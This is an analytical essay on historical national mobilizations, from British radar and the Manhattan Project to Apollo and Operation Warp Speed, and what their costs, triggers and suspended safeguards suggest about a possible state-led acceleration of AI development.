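# National mobilizations from radar to Operation Warp Speed, and what they suggest about a sudden acceleration of AI

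## Five national mobilizations and why AI forecasters study them

A national mobilization is a government effort that makes one technical goal urgent and gives it exceptional funding, priority for people and materials, and exemptions from ordinary rules. Five well-known examples are radar, the Manhattan Project, American aircraft production in the Second World War, the Apollo program and Operation Warp Speed. The earliest began in Britain in 1935 and the latest in the United States in 2020. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) study them because AI forecasts usually extend trends produced by private investment, and a government that treated AI as it once treated the atomic bomb could push progress above those trends. It could also suspend some of the checks that slow the work down.

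### The five cases

Radar finds aircraft and ships by sending out short pulses of radio waves and timing the echoes. Scientists in several countries had the idea in the 1930s, and Britain, which feared German bombers, moved fastest. Early in 1935 the radio scientist Robert Watson-Watt and his colleague A. F. Wilkins detected an aircraft by its echo near Daventry. The Air Ministry's advisers quickly secured £10,000, and by 13 May a team of four had moved to Orford Ness on the Suffolk coast, according to Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*. In December the Treasury earmarked £1 million. An air exercise in 1937 went well enough that the government ordered twenty more stations that August, according to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*. But the original five, which guarded the Thames estuary, were not all complete until March 1938.

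The American radar effort accelerated after September 1940, when a British mission under Sir Henry Tizard brought the cavity magnetron to Washington. The magnetron produced powerful radio waves only centimetres long, which an antenna small enough for an aeroplane could focus into a sharp beam. A new laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened early in November and flew a working set in March 1941. According to the official history, the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy's *Radar* (1945), no microwave equipment reached operational use in 1941. By July 1945 the army and navy had received about $2.7 billion of radar of all kinds. TIME's *Science* (1945) put the spending at nearly $3 billion, one and a half times what the country had spent on atomic bombs.

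The Manhattan Project built those bombs. President Franklin Roosevelt gave secret, tentative approval in January 1942 and final approval in December. The Army Corps of Engineers ran the work, with uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, plutonium plants at Hanford in Washington State and a design laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. A plutonium bomb worked in a test in July 1945, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts the cost up to 1946 at $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars.

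Aircraft production was far larger and required much less new science. In May 1940 Roosevelt asked for the capacity to build 50,000 planes a year. Two prominent economists, Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets, had estimated that the country lacked the capacity to meet that target, according to *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023). American factories made 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*. Much of the gain came from building standard models on production lines instead of making planes nearly by hand. Most contracts repaid a company's audited costs and added a fixed fee. From mid-1940 to August 1945 industry delivered nearly 300,000 military aircraft for close to $45 billion, almost a quarter of all American spending on munitions, according to General Aviation News' *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War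 II* (2020).

In April 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked whether the United States had a chance of beating the Soviet Union to the Moon. He committed to a landing in May, and the Apollo program first put people on the Moon in July 1969, with Apollo 11. NASA, the civilian space agency, could answer Kennedy quickly because it had considered plans for a crewed landing as early as 1959. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the program's cost at $25.8 billion for 1960 to 1973, about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, with spending peaking in 1966, three years before the landing. NASA's own total, which the Congressional Research Service uses, is $19.4 billion.

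Operation Warp Speed was a partnership between the US health and defense departments to speed up the development and delivery of COVID-19 vaccines. The government announced it on 15 May 2020, with a goal of 300 million doses, the first of them available by January 2021. In December the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, granted two vaccines emergency use authorization, which requires less evidence than full approval. Vaccinations began on 14 December. But companies had released only 63.7 million doses by the end of January, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by the office that audits federal spending for Congress. The departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. GAO's *The Funding* reports commitments of at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021.

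| Case | Start | First working result | Months | Total cost (dollars or pounds of the time) | Peak yearly share of GDP | Who owned the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, Britain | December 1935 (Treasury money) | March 1938 (five stations) | 27 | £1 million earmarked at the start | – | Government |
| Microwave radar, US | October 1940 (project proposed) | March 1941 (test flight) | 5 | $2.7 billion delivered by July 1945, all US radar | – | Government, through contracts with universities and companies |
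| Manhattan Project | January 1942 | July 1945 (bomb test) | 42 | $2.2 billion | 0.4% | Government, with industrial contractors |
| Aircraft production | May 1940 | 1944 (96,318 built in the year) | 55, to the end of 1944 | about $45 billion | 10% of pre-war GDP | Private companies, many in factories the government paid for |
| Apollo | May 1961 | July 1969 (landing) | 98 | $25.8 billion | 0.8% (all of NASA) | Government, with industrial contractors |
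| Operation Warp Speed | May 2020 | December 2020 (authorization) | 7 | at least $20 billion by March 2021 | about 0.06% | Private companies |

The figures in the table are less comparable than they look. The shares for the Manhattan Project and NASA come from *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. The Congressional Research Service counts Apollo without the rest of NASA and gets 0.4%. Ilzetzki measures aircraft against the prewar economy, which was much smaller than the wartime economy that built them. The Warp Speed share is $13 billion divided by an American GDP of roughly $21 trillion. Radar has dashes where its costs are available here only as an opening sum or a total over several years.

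The months need even more care, because "first working result" means an experimental set in one row and an entire industry at full output in another. The count also starts at the government's commitment, when much of the science had often already been done. The first COVID-19 vaccine trials had begun by the end of March 2020, before Warp Speed existed, and some companies could use data from earlier vaccines of the same type. The seven months given for a vaccine are therefore accurate for the mobilization but understate how long the technology took to develop. The Manhattan Project drew on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, and Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* lists this first among its objections to the comparison with AI.

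### The forecasting question

Progress in AI depends heavily on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Companies have increased it at a fairly steady rate, so forecasters can extrapolate the trend. Berg and Ho asked how a state-led project would change that trend. In their scenario, the US government starts a project that pools private companies' computing power and spends about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. They estimate that this could bring the largest training run forward by about two years, but they did not predict that such a project will happen. They assumed ample investment and political support and looked mainly at physical limits such as chips and electricity.

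That assumption depends on people signing contracts, waiving permits and deciding which reviews can wait. The historical cases give some indication of how long this takes, which we can't work out from the physics of chips and power plants. They are also relevant to risk, since a rule that delays a project by three months may be the one that would have caught a dangerous mistake.

Talk of a national AI project is already common in Washington. Late in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites both in arguing that nuclear comparisons now dominate AI policy and lead it astray. By contrast, *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*,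 from the Washington think tank CSIS, embraces the comparison and argues that the Army should organize such an effort. The White House's flagship project is the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched in November 2025 to combine AI, supercomputers and the national laboratories for scientific research. Officials have likened its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. According to 虎嗅网's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, the Energy Department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications in July 2026, and the federal commitment exceeds $5 billion.

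The $5 billion for Genesis is very little for a mobilization, though it is a lot for research grants. Berg and Ho calculate that the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be about $122 billion a year in today's economy. Even if the government spent the $5 billion in a single year, Genesis would reach about 4% of that level.

The economic historian Adam Tooze sees ownership as a bigger difference than money between the Manhattan Project and AI. Tooze (2026), in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new 'Manhattan Project'"), describes the bomb effort as a model of state-run industrial policy, whereas AI came out of private companies, from the technology and business of search engines and advertising, and now depends on Wall Street for money. If Tooze is right, the closest precedents for AI in the table may be the two that people invoke least, aircraft and vaccines,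 where the government paid companies that stayed private and was their main customer.

### Exemptions and safeguards

One of the two most useful observations for a forecaster in each case is the interval between the government's decision and each exemption from a rule that would normally bind the work, such as competitive bidding or a legislative vote on the money. Sometimes the interval is zero. Roosevelt paid for the early bomb research out of special funds he controlled, so the work escaped the normal scrutiny of appropriations from the beginning. Courts, legislators and the press would have some time to react if the interval were a year, but almost none if it were a week.

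The other is what became of the safeguards. A safeguard is any rule, person or body able to stop, delay or change the work for reasons of safety, law or honest spending. It survived if it kept its power during the mobilization and used it at least once at the expense of the schedule. The last condition matters because a safeguard can keep its formal authority after losing its real influence. Congress kept its constitutional control of spending during the Manhattan Project, for example, but officials turned away members who tried to look into the project. Representative Albert Engel of Michigan threatened to raise the matter on the House floor, then relented, and his challenge did not delay the work.

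The test is strict and will miss some safeguards that worked. Engineers may follow a rule for years because they know an inspector could enforce it, but an inspector who never has to act leaves no evidence of having had an effect. So a count of survivors is better read as a minimum.

### "A new Manhattan Project"

To study how the Manhattan Project became a byword for ambitious research, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, searched Google's collection of digitized books for "a Manhattan Project for" and "a new Manhattan Project". Both phrases were rare during the Cold War and became more common only after the Soviet Union fell. By 2013, Wellerstein was getting news alerts almost every week about a new call for a Manhattan Project for causes such as cancer, solar power, protecting the island of Manhattan from the rising sea, cybersecurity, and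 nutritional supplements.

People usually use the phrase "Manhattan Project" to mean a big government investment in science. Wellerstein objects that this leaves out most of what the project was. Secrecy shaped all of it, although it failed to keep out Soviet spies. The project's security officers would have visited anyone who publicly called for an atomic bomb program. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, told Roosevelt in December 1942 that defending the budget before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous" to secrecy. Bush guessed that the project would cost $400 million, and it cost about five times that. The final cost was nearly fifteen times an earlier estimate of $148 million, which the Congressional Research Service cites. The project's purpose also changed. Scientists had begun the work to deter a German bomb, which Germany never came near to building, and the project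 ended by supplying weapons for use against Japan. A group of Chicago scientists tried to open a discussion of that change, but those in power never took their proposals seriously.

The Manhattan Project was mainly an industrial effort. Around 80% of its money went to the production sites at Hanford and Oak Ridge, and about 4% to the laboratory at Los Alamos. At its peak, in June 1944, it employed some 125,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. This is the part of Wellerstein's account that best fits AI, since a national AI project would also put much of its money into chips, buildings and power.

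Martin and Halina, writing around 2019, add that such comparisons gain authority from a famous success. Some of their own contrasts are now out of date. They put the bomb's cost at about $30 billion in today's money and saw no AI program near that level, but by mid-2025 Berg and Ho valued the hardware for AI training in the United States at about $99 billion. Rival companies hold that hardware, which is still a difference from the bomb project. Another contrast holds up better. Everyone at the Trinity test in July 1945 knew that the bomb had worked, while researchers do not agree on what would count as artificial general intelligence.

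### What five successes can and cannot show

The five cases can lend a forecast more authority than they should, because all of them are famous, largely because they worked. A single case is enough to prove that something is possible, and it can also show how it happened: who signed what, on which date, and which objection carried weight. But forecasters can't use five cases chosen this way to estimate how often governments mobilize or how often mobilizations fail. The cases also aren't independent, since three belong to the same war and share people and agencies.

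Most observers consider the results of American energy research after the 1973 oil embargo weaker than those of the Manhattan Project and Apollo. President Jimmy Carter called the energy effort the "moral equivalent of war", and over 35 years the government spent $118 billion in 2008 dollars on energy technology, nearly as much as on the other two programs together. Annual spending, however, never exceeded about 0.1% of GDP. One of the best-known ventures, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, was meant to back large plants that industry found too risky. It closed in 1986, after energy prices had fallen and the Reagan administration had withdrawn support. The Congressional Research Service notes that, unlike the bomb and the Moon landing, energy policy had several conflicting goals, and the eventual buyer of the technology was the private market rather than the government.

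AI looks more like energy than like the atomic bomb in both respects, because it has many goals and mostly private customers. The parallel is limited, since synthetic fuel never found a market at 1980s prices, while AI companies already have paying customers. But it is a reason to doubt that declaring a Manhattan Project for AI would be enough to produce one.

The same selection affects the months in the table. A mobilization that never produced a working result has no second date, so the table could not include it, and the intervals of 5 to 98 months describe only efforts that produced one.

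## What set off the historical mobilizations

Measuring a mobilization from the government's commitment leaves out the time people spent asking for one, which was a year and a half or more in three of the five cases. Albert Einstein signed his letter to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb 26 months before the president backed a serious effort. NASA's planners settled on a Moon landing 23 months before Kennedy did. Roosevelt heard an alarming report on German air power 19 months before he asked for 50,000 planes.

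On one account, governments mobilized when four conditions were met: a technical route that experts believed in, a shock or a feared rival, an adviser with access to the head of government, and an organization able to start at once. All four are easy to find in a success after the fact. A harder test is to examine the period before each commitment, when warnings were available but the government did little. If the account is right, at least one condition should have been missing then.

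### Radar

British radar had the shortest wait. By January 1935 an official had asked Watson-Watt whether a radio "death ray" could melt metal or disable a pilot. Wilkins calculated that it could not, but that an aircraft should reflect enough energy to be detected at a useful distance. Penley's *Early Radar History* says a new air defence committee under Henry Tizard heard this at its first meeting, on 28 January. UKSSDC's *The invention of Radar* dates Watson-Watt's draft of a fuller memorandum to 12 February. When the committee's supporters asked Air Marshal Hugh Dowding for £10,000, he wanted a simple practical demonstration first.

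He got his demonstration on 26 February, 29 days after that first meeting. Instead of building a transmitter, the men used the beam from a BBC short-wave station at Daventry. They parked a van with a receiver nearby and had a bomber fly back and forth through the beam. Bournemouth University's *The Daventry Demonstration* puts the range of the echoes at up to eight miles. The research team was at work on the Suffolk coast 76 days later. By late June it could detect a flying boat at 17 miles, and soon afterwards the range over the sea reached 40 miles, according to Bournemouth University's *After the Daventry Demonstration*, though the Royal Air Force wanted 100 miles.

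No single event set off Britain's work on radar. Britain already feared German bombers but lacked proof that radar worked, and that proof cost very little to get. Securing the first £10,000 required access to Dowding, but not to the prime minister.

In the United States, the Tizard mission of September 1940 had a similar effect. Roosevelt had set up the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) under Vannevar Bush in June to pay for military research, so American officials already had an organization that could act. The mission gave the NDRC the magnetron, and the new laboratory at MIT opened within about two months.

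### The atomic bomb

Physicists announced the fission of uranium in January 1939. In March, George Pegram of Columbia University arranged for the physicist Enrico Fermi to meet Navy officials, who expressed interest but offered nothing more. The refugee physicist Leo Szilard then helped Einstein write to Roosevelt. In the letter, dated 2 August, Einstein wrote that "extremely powerful bombs" might be possible and that Germany was probably already supporting the research. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, took the letter to the White House on 11 October. Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about the money, but changed his mind over breakfast the next day, according to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter*. In the Nuclear Museum's account, he told Sachs, "What you are after is to see the Nazis don't blow us up." A government committee on uranium met on 21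 October.

By the autumn of 1939, the bomb effort had a feared rival and an advocate who met with the president twice in two days, but it moved slowly for the next two years. Smyth records in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history published in 1945, that the Army and Navy had provided only $6,000 by February 1940. In April the committee learned that Germany had reportedly set aside a large section of a leading Berlin institute for uranium research. The committee made no definite recommendation, partly because it was waiting for measurements at Columbia of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. In June a group of physicists proposed about $140,000 of work, but the first contract, in November, was for $40,000.

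Poor organization was part of what held back the uranium effort at first, since its committee met informally and had little money. But from June 1940 the committee reported to Bush's NDRC, which could fund research quickly when it wanted to. By November 1941 the NDRC had approved several million dollars for the MIT radar laboratory and about $300,000 for uranium, spread over sixteen projects. Both programs had the same chairman and president during the same war, but the radar laboratory had flown a working set in March, while American reviews of uranium had not yet convinced Bush.

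A British committee codenamed MAUD changed that. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an Energy Department history, Bush and his deputy James Conant received the committee's draft report in July 1941, a few days after an American review had disappointed Bush. The British had concluded that a large enough mass of purified uranium-235 would fission even with fast neutrons, allowing a chain reaction to finish before the material blew itself apart. Conant received the official version on 3 October, and six days later Bush took the findings to Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace.

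At their meeting on 9 October 1941, Roosevelt told Bush to move as quickly as possible but not to go beyond research and development, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. He also said he could find the money. Reed, a physicist who has studied the documents, points out that the official historians Hewlett and Anderson consider this the fundamental decision. Bush had already begun reorganizing the work when the tentative approval came in January 1942, as a handwritten "OK" on a report he had sent in November.

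Japan attacked Pearl Harbor 59 days after the October meeting, so the attack can't have been the original trigger, but it did remove most of the limits on money. According to the encyclopedia article *S 1 Executive Committee*, Roosevelt approved the Army's takeover of the project on 17 June 1942, and General Leslie Groves became its director on 23 September. That was 349 days after Roosevelt's meeting with Bush. A forecaster watching for "the decision" to build the bomb would have had at least four dates to choose from, most of them secret.

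The Nuclear Museum puts more of the blame for the delay on the uranium committee's negative attitude. Refugee scientists who disagreed with the committee thought Germany had a two-year lead and might have a weapon by 1942 or 1943. The committee's attitude is hard to separate from the lack of evidence, because the committee was waiting for evidence while funding very little of the research needed to produce it. The MAUD committee built on theoretical work that two refugee physicists in Britain had begun in 1940, so a more energetic American committee might have reached the MAUD committee's conclusion perhaps a year earlier.

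### Aircraft

Roosevelt needed no persuading to build more aircraft. On 13 October 1938, two weeks after the Munich agreement, William Bullitt, his ambassador in Paris, came home with an account of French fears of the German bomber fleet. On 14 November the president told his military advisers that he wanted an Army air force of 20,000 planes and factories able to build 24,000 a year. He expected Congress to allow about half, so he asked for a plan for 10,000. According to *Rearming Begins*, a chapter of the official Army history, the generals also wanted pilots, air bases and weapons for the ground forces, which left only $180 million for combat planes out of the $500 million Roosevelt thought he could get. The program that the Air Corps began in the spring of 1939 was for 5,500 planes in all.

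For more than eight months after war broke out in September 1939, the United States took "no further decisive steps to rearm itself", according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the service's official history. As late as April 1940, the House of Representatives seemed ready to cut the War Department's request by 9.5%.

Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940. Four days later Roosevelt told reporters that he was waiting for figures to put in a defense message (*Press Conference*, 1940). On 16 May he asked Congress for 50,000 planes and the capacity to build that many every year. In *Address Delivered by President Roosevelt to the Congress* (1940), he requested $896 million for defense immediately and authority to sign contracts for another $286 million. The country had built roughly 50,000 aircraft in total since the Wright brothers' first flight. No responsible officer in the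 War Department had suggested that number, and the Air Corps had just finished studying how to add 800 combat planes.

The aircraft industry already had some capacity to expand from. Roosevelt told Congress that the number of warplanes it could build annually had more than doubled in a year, from about 6,000, mainly because of foreign orders. France and Britain, fearing Germany, had paid for some of the expansion that the United States had been politically unwilling to fund.

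### Apollo

NASA's planners chose a lunar landing as their long-range goal in June 1959, but put it "beyond 1970". President Dwight Eisenhower opposed a landing. In December 1960 a White House science panel estimated that Apollo, then a more modest program, would cost $8 billion, and that a landing would add $26 billion to $38 billion. Eisenhower replied that he was "not about to hock his jewels", according to Logsdon's *Project Apollo*.

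A NASA working group was far more optimistic. In its final report, in February 1961, it estimated that a Moon landing would cost $7 billion, could happen between 1968 and 1971, and would require no scientific breakthrough. Kennedy therefore inherited a technical plan and an agency to carry it out. NASA's new head, James Webb, made his case to Kennedy in person on 22 March. Kennedy approved more money for rockets but would not restore the funds for the Apollo spacecraft. He planned to leave that decision until the end of the year.

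Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April. Two days later Kennedy met his advisers, and Hugh Dryden, Webb's deputy, said that catching up might take a crash program like the Manhattan Project and cost as much as $40 billion. On 17 April Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs, but the invasion soon failed. On 20 April Kennedy (1961), in *Memorandum for Vice President*, asked Lyndon Johnson for a space program with "dramatic results in which we could win". Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation of Space Program*, replied eight days later that a Moon landing by 1966 or 1967 was the first dramatic project in which the Americans could beat the Soviets. Kennedy announced the goal on 25 May, 43 days after Gagarin's flight and 64 days after turning Webb down.

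It is unclear how much the Bay of Pigs mattered. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, was sure it had some effect but thought nobody could measure it, according to American Spacecraft's *The Soviet Challenge Renewed*. Gagarin's flight had already led to the 14 April meeting, so the invasion probably hastened a decision already under way. The cost estimates had much less influence. They varied by tens of billions of dollars within a few months, and Kennedy told Congress to expect "seven to nine billion dollars additional over the next five years", close to the lowest estimate.

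### Operation Warp Speed

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and the White House launched Operation Warp Speed four months later. Much of the work was already under way by then. The health department's fact sheet *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* (HHS, 2020) lists among the operation's actions an agreement with Johnson & Johnson on 30 March, 46 days before the launch, and one with Moderna on 16 April. Jacobs and Armstrong (2020), in *The U.S. has a new plan to fast-track a COVID-19 vaccine*, reported on 30 April that officials were organizing a "Manhattan Project-style effort". The president's announcement on 15 May gave the work new leaders and a public goal.

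Operation Warp Speed had many technical routes to choose from. By the launch, government experts had narrowed more than 100 candidate vaccines to 14, according to BioPharma Dive. CIDRAP's *Trump taps new team to develop, deploy COVID-19 vaccine* reported that Moncef Slaoui, the former drug executive whom Trump put in charge, said early trial data had made him more confident. The threat was the virus rather than a rival. The health secretary sat in the cabinet, so the department did not need an outsider like Sachs to reach the president. None of these conditions clearly arrived last, which may be why the wait was so much shorter than the ones before the bomb, the 50,000 planes and Apollo.

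### Which part was missing

| Case | First warning or proposal | What changed | Commitment | Total wait | Wait after the change | Part that came last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, Britain | 28 January 1935 | Daventry test, 26 February 1935 | 13 May 1935 (team at work) | 3½ months | 76 days | Technical route |
| Microwave radar, US | – | Magnetron arrives, September 1940 | November 1940 (laboratory opens) | – | about 2 months | Technical route |
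| Atomic bomb | 2 August 1939 | Draft British report, July 1941 | 9 October 1941 | 26 months | about 12 weeks | Technical route |
| Aircraft | 13 October 1938 | German attack, 10 May 1940 | 16 May 1940 | 19 months | 6 days | Shock |
| Apollo | June 1959 | Gagarin's flight, 12 April 1961 | 25 May 1961 | 23 months | 43 days | Shock |
| Operation Warp Speed | January 2020 | – | 15 May 2020 | 4 months | – | Unclear |

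The waits after the change ranged from six days to about three months, even where the total wait was around two years. A long record of ignored warnings is therefore weak evidence that a government will keep ignoring them.

The kind of event that prompted a government to act seems to have depended on who controlled the money. Roosevelt could pay for the early bomb work from special funds, and Dowding could release the first money for radar, so both men waited for technical evidence but didn't need a public event. The aircraft program and Apollo needed large sums from Congress, and both presidents acted after a foreign success that every voter could read about. The pattern rests on only four cases, but it makes sense, because a secret report can persuade a president, while several hundred members of Congress usually need something more visible.

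Roosevelt's attempt of November 1938 is a problem for the four-part account. American industry knew how to build planes, Munich had been a shock, the president himself was the advocate, and the Air Corps existed, yet he got only a fraction of what he wanted. Explaining this by saying that Munich wasn't shocking enough would be circular, because it judges a shock by whether a mobilization followed. Nobody had a rule in advance that would have identified the fall of western Europe as the trigger rather than the invasion of Poland, or Gagarin's flight rather than Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. The account is better at explaining why a mobilization was unlikely at a given moment than at predicting that one was about to begin.

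The shocks that fell short still mattered because they left organizations behind. Sputnik led to the creation of NASA the following year, though not to a Moon program. Munich led to a disappointing air program, but also to French and British orders that enlarged American factories. When the next shock came, the government could act in days or weeks because of what had been built after the earlier one.

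### Mistaken races

The four-part account does not require the feared rival to be real. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) examines two American efforts whose advocates wrongly thought they were racing a totalitarian enemy. Belfield wrote it partly to warn AI researchers who might one day believe the same about China.

The earlier of the two is the Manhattan Project. In June 1942, the month Roosevelt approved the Army's takeover, Germany decided against a full bomb program. German officials and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and industry needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German program, also could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The Americans didn't know any of this, and a year later Bush was still telling Roosevelt that Germany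 might be ahead.

The other is the "missile gap". The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. A month later the Gaither Report, by a panel advising Eisenhower, claimed that the United States was falling behind in missiles. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, worked seventy-hour weeks on how to deter a surprise attack by those missiles. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, when the United States had about forty.

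Belfield thinks the mistaken fear brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade and large missile forces by about five years. Those figures are guesses about a history that didn't happen, and the estimate for the bomb depends on how willing Congress would have been to fund it in peacetime. The claim that fear sped up these weapons is more convincing than the estimates of how much. Without the fear of Hitler, Szilard and his friends would have had little reason to press for a bomb in 1939.

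It's less clear what better intelligence could have changed. Even a perfect spy in Berlin could not have reported Germany's decision before June 1942, eight months after Roosevelt committed to the research. The spy could have reported how small the German effort was, which might have weakened the case for rushing into production. Better intelligence could have made far more difference to the belief in a missile gap, which lasted almost four years. Some better information was already available from Army and Navy analysts who doubted the gap, but officials sidelined their views.

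Accurate intelligence about a rival seems to do very little once a country has committed to a project, so it is probably worth much more beforehand. The physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in the autumn of 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, and he was the only scientist to resign from the Manhattan Project over it. A commenter on Belfield's essay noted that others at Los Alamos had the same information and stayed. Belfield agreed that stopping such a project is probably harder than not starting one, and added that American missile building did not slow after 1961 either.

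Another reader objected that all this is hindsight. In 1939 German scientists had just discovered fission, and Hitler's government was clearly willing to use any weapon it had. Even a modest chance of a Nazi monopoly on the bomb could have made waiting for proof the worse mistake. Belfield largely accepts this and calls the scientists "arguably right, ex ante" to join, so there is little disagreement about 1939. The criticism is stronger for 1944 and 1961, when the programs continued even though the evidence had changed.

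The essay also can't show how often governments wrongly believe they are in a race, because Belfield says the two cases were chosen as cautionary tales. Governments also underestimate real rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

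## What could set off a mobilization for AI

As of December 2026, AI clearly meets three of the four conditions for a mobilization. There is a feared rival in China, whose models are only 90 days behind American ones by some estimates, according to a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The heads of AI companies have access to the president, and *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) describes a White House summit with them in September. The companies also have the staff and hardware to start at once. The fourth condition, a technical route that experts believe in, deserves the closest look because the lack of one delayed the atomic bomb by two years.

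### Is AI on the runway?

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) describe a field as having reached its "runway" once researchers have made the key theoretical breakthroughs and can state the remaining problems clearly enough for a massively funded engineering project to solve them. Before that, extra money does little. They argue that even if the US government had spent 40% of GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew which problems to pay people to solve. By 1942, physicists had divided the work into problems, such as enrichment and metallurgy, that separate teams could work on at the same time.

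Levin and Maas imagined a government AI "sprint" with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects, more than private companies could afford. It would spend about 0.4% of GDP a year, or roughly $80 billion in 2020. By their figures, the Manhattan Project and Apollo reached the same share at their peaks. The sprint would shorten a path of more than a decade to between about three and a half years, the time the bomb took, and eight years, the time the Moon landing took.

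In 2020 Levin and Maas thought AI had most likely not yet reached its runway, the stage at which more money could speed up the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI at least as capable as people at every kind of mental work. Almost no leading laboratory claimed to have a full plan for building it, and none had secured even a few billion dollars a year. Levin and Maas also allowed that the field might already be on the runway, if bigger models with more data and computing power were enough. Or there might never be a runway, because the last step could be a single cheap discovery that more money would not speed up.

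They also proposed six signs by which outsiders might recognize the runway. The right-hand column below applies them to late 2026.

| Sign | What would count | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known sub-problems | A list of problems whose solutions would add up to AGI | Weak: researchers don't agree on what AGI is |
| Production function | A measured relation between inputs and performance | Partial: forecasters can extrapolate training compute, but not say how much AGI needs |
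| Capital intensity | Progress that depends more on hardware than on rare insights | Strong |
| Parallel approaches | Several ways around each obstacle | Fairly strong: rival companies work separately |
| Fast feedback | Quick tests of new ideas | Strong in mathematics and code, weaker for tasks in the physical world |
| Behaviour of insiders | Sudden changes in companies' spending or in government policy | Strong for companies, mixed for governments |

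The case that AI is ready for a mobilization is much stronger than it was in 2020, but the lack of an agreed goal is a serious weakness, as Martin and Halina also stressed.

Private companies have also started the sprint themselves, which doesn't fit Levin and Maas's definition. The AI training hardware that Berg and Ho counted in the United States in mid-2025 was worth about $99 billion, more than the yearly budget that Levin and Maas thought only a state could afford. Ten times as much hardware would cost about $1 trillion, which is over 3% of American GDP and roughly eight times the Manhattan Project's peak share. These comparisons are rough because they set a stock of hardware against a year's spending. Still, a government that joined now could not multiply the effort as it might have done in 2020. Berg and Ho think a state-led project could gain two years, which would matter in a race,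 but Levin and Maas envisioned a much bigger acceleration.

Officials may start a crash program to build AGI before the science is ready. Levin and Maas expect a government that believes such a program could succeed to assume that its rivals could succeed too, and to start first, even if it has doubts about the science. They think DARPA, the American defence research agency, has already misjudged once whether such a program could work. From 1983 to 1993, it spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, pursuing what people would now call AGI with a very primitive idea of what that required. Anyone forecasting a mobilization therefore has to consider what officials believe as well as the state of the field.

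### Triggers that everyone would see

A national AI project on the scale of Berg and Ho's $122 billion a year would need money from Congress, which would probably take a shock that every voter could see. A war or blockade over Taiwan would be the closest parallel to the German attack of May 1940. The president would decide how to respond, and Congress would probably vote on money within days or weeks. In February 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi Jinping had told his armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, but that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade.

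But such a war would also cut off the main input, advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's supply, including the chips that Nvidia designs for AI. It announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there more than four years later. Even with unlimited money, a government could not replace Taiwan's factories in the first year of a war. The closest precedent may be the rubber shortage of 1942, when Japan's conquests in Southeast Asia cut off about nine-tenths of the United States' natural rubber supply. The government rationed tyres while it paid for synthetic rubber plants. In a Taiwan crisis, officials would probably begin in the same way, by deciding who could use the chips already in the country. That would be a mobilization in the full sense, since AI work would get priority over other users, but the largest training runs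 might not grow much faster than before.

A sudden Chinese lead in AI would leave the supply of chips intact. The United States faced something similar in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day, and President Trump called the release a wake-up call, but no mobilization followed. Sputnik alone did not lead to a Moon program either, so the lack of a mobilization after R1 may show only that the first shock was too small. R1 was also less frightening than a satellite overhead because Americans could download it for free.

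The American lead of about 90 days makes another such surprise quite likely, because one good Chinese release or one delayed American release could close it for a while. The small gap also makes each surprise less of a shock. A visible military use of superior Chinese AI would be far more likely to make Congress act than a higher test score. The president would then have to decide whether more money was the right response, since American companies already have a lot of it and China's lead might have come from theft or a clever method.

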